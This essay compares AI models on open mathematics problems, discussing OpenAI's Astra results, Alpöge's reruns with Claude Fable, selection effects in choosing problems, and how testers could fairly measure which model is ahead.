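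Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous problem about networks, after OpenAI told it not to give up. Anthropic gives a similar account of a result in number theory, where an employee mostly sent Claude messages such as "keep going". These messages seem to have helped Claude get past its early doubts about making progress.

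These are anecdotes, and none includes a count of how often the same model succeeded without encouragement. If the effect is real, followers have less of an advantage than it seems. Barreto and Price didn't know that their problems were solvable, so anyone can give a model this kind of confidence even before the first success.

### Rerunning the ten August problems

OpenAI's ten Astra results of August 1 gave outsiders a list of problems for testing other models. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, reports that Alpöge ran Anthropic's Claude Fable on the ten problems and that it had solved five after about 24 hours. Alpöge said that Fable worked autonomously from a generic prompt, with no internet access, much as in his earlier work on unit distances.

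He thought Fable and Astra had found essentially the same argument on only one of the five problems, which was in geometry. The different arguments make it less likely that Fable had seen OpenAI's proofs. Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol both also solved a sixth problem from the list, in group theory, through their ordinary chat interfaces.

The critic Gary Marcus mocked OpenAI for having no control group. Elliot Glazer had suspected that Astra was not a step change beyond Sol, and he thought Alpöge's results fitted this view. Mowshowitz agreed that OpenAI should at least have given Sol the same problems with a similar budget.

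Astra's ten out of ten is perfect only because OpenAI chose the problems after Astra had solved them, which makes Fable's five out of ten look much worse by comparison. Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company had tried other major problems without success. Suppose two equally good models each have a 10% chance of solving each of 100 problems. The first tries them all and solves ten. If the second then gets one try at each of those ten, it will solve only one on average. If the chance were 50% per problem, it would solve five on average, as many as Fable solved in Alpöge's runs.

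OpenAI could compare the models fairly by rerunning Astra on the same ten problems from scratch. If Astra solved nine again, it is probably better than Fable at problems of this kind, but if it solved five, the two would look equal. It would also help to run Astra on a problem that Fable solved first, such as the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known conjecture in algebra that Fable had already disproved for Alpöge.

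Fable may also have had advantages that the score doesn't show. Alpöge's post gives neither the number of runs nor their cost. He knew each problem had a solution, so he had good reason to keep trying after failures that would have made OpenAI move on to another problem.

Henry Yuen, who had worked on one of the ten problems for years, tried an older model, GPT-5.5, on it about a month before OpenAI's announcement and got little progress. Fable later solved that problem in Alpöge's test. This one comparison suggests some improvement between the two models, but it is weak evidence because Yuen's attempt was informal and he may have spent far less on it.

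### Unused ability or a better model

Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic engineer, called the Mythos result a sign of "serious overhang", meaning that models could already make discoveries that nobody had asked them for. If he is right, the date of a first success marks when somebody first asked a good enough model, which may be months after such a model first existed. GPT-5.5 was already publicly available when OpenAI announced the disproof, and it needed only a small hint.

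Litt's comments in the companion paper support this explanation. Human mathematicians choose a few questions and try to understand them deeply, whereas laboratories have had their best results by running models through entire lists of problems. A laboratory that goes through a list first will collect many first successes, even if its rivals have equally good models.

Mowshowitz defends the first model by comparing mathematics with computer security. Mythos can search a large program for weaknesses without knowing where they are. Other models can often find the same weaknesses, but only after someone shows them the exact lines of code. He thinks Astra has a similar advantage on open problems, though he says outsiders don't have enough information to be sure.

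The comparison is weaker for mathematics than for security. Pointing a model to a few lines in a huge program eliminates much of the search for the weakness. An open problem comes with a precise statement, so choosing one gives the model no hint about how to solve it. If Fable can solve a problem from a generic prompt in a reasonable number of runs, it could have done so before August 1.

Knowing which problems to pick saves a lot of money. If a model can solve one problem in 50, a laboratory working through the list pays for 50 attempts per success, while a follower who tries only the solved problems pays for far fewer. Alpöge's reruns are therefore good evidence that Fable could solve some of the ten problems, but they don't show what it would have cost Anthropic to find those problems first.

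The GPT-5.5 case is less clear because Ma gave the hint to the model itself. We don't know how often GPT-5.5 succeeds on the original prompt, so we can't tell whether the hint only reduced the number of runs needed or let the model solve a problem it otherwise couldn't.

Testers could remove most of these doubts by running every model at the same time on one fixed list of unsolved problems, with the same prompt and no hints, and keeping all the answers secret until every run had finished. Epoch AI's September test came close to this. Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures in that test, while Sol and two versions of Fable solved none. Together with the reruns, this suggests that Astra was ahead on very hard problems, even though Fable could match it on at least half of the August list.

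A larger test would also show whether the models solve the same problems. Suppose two models each solve 10 problems out of 500. If both have a 2% chance on every problem, they will usually solve entirely different ones, and luck decides who gets credit for each. If both solve the same ten, either model could solve those problems, and the credit goes to whichever laboratory tries them first. If one model solves ten and the other solves two different ones, equal ability is an unlikely explanation, because equally able models would give the first a lead that large only about 2% of the time.

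Testers could measure the value of a hint by taking conjectures that researchers have recently disproved but not yet published, and telling the model in a random half of the runs that a counterexample exists. If the hint raised the success rate from 10% to 12%, a rival's quick match would be good evidence that the rival could have come first. If it raised the rate from 1% to 50%, a match would show little about what the rival could have done without the hint.
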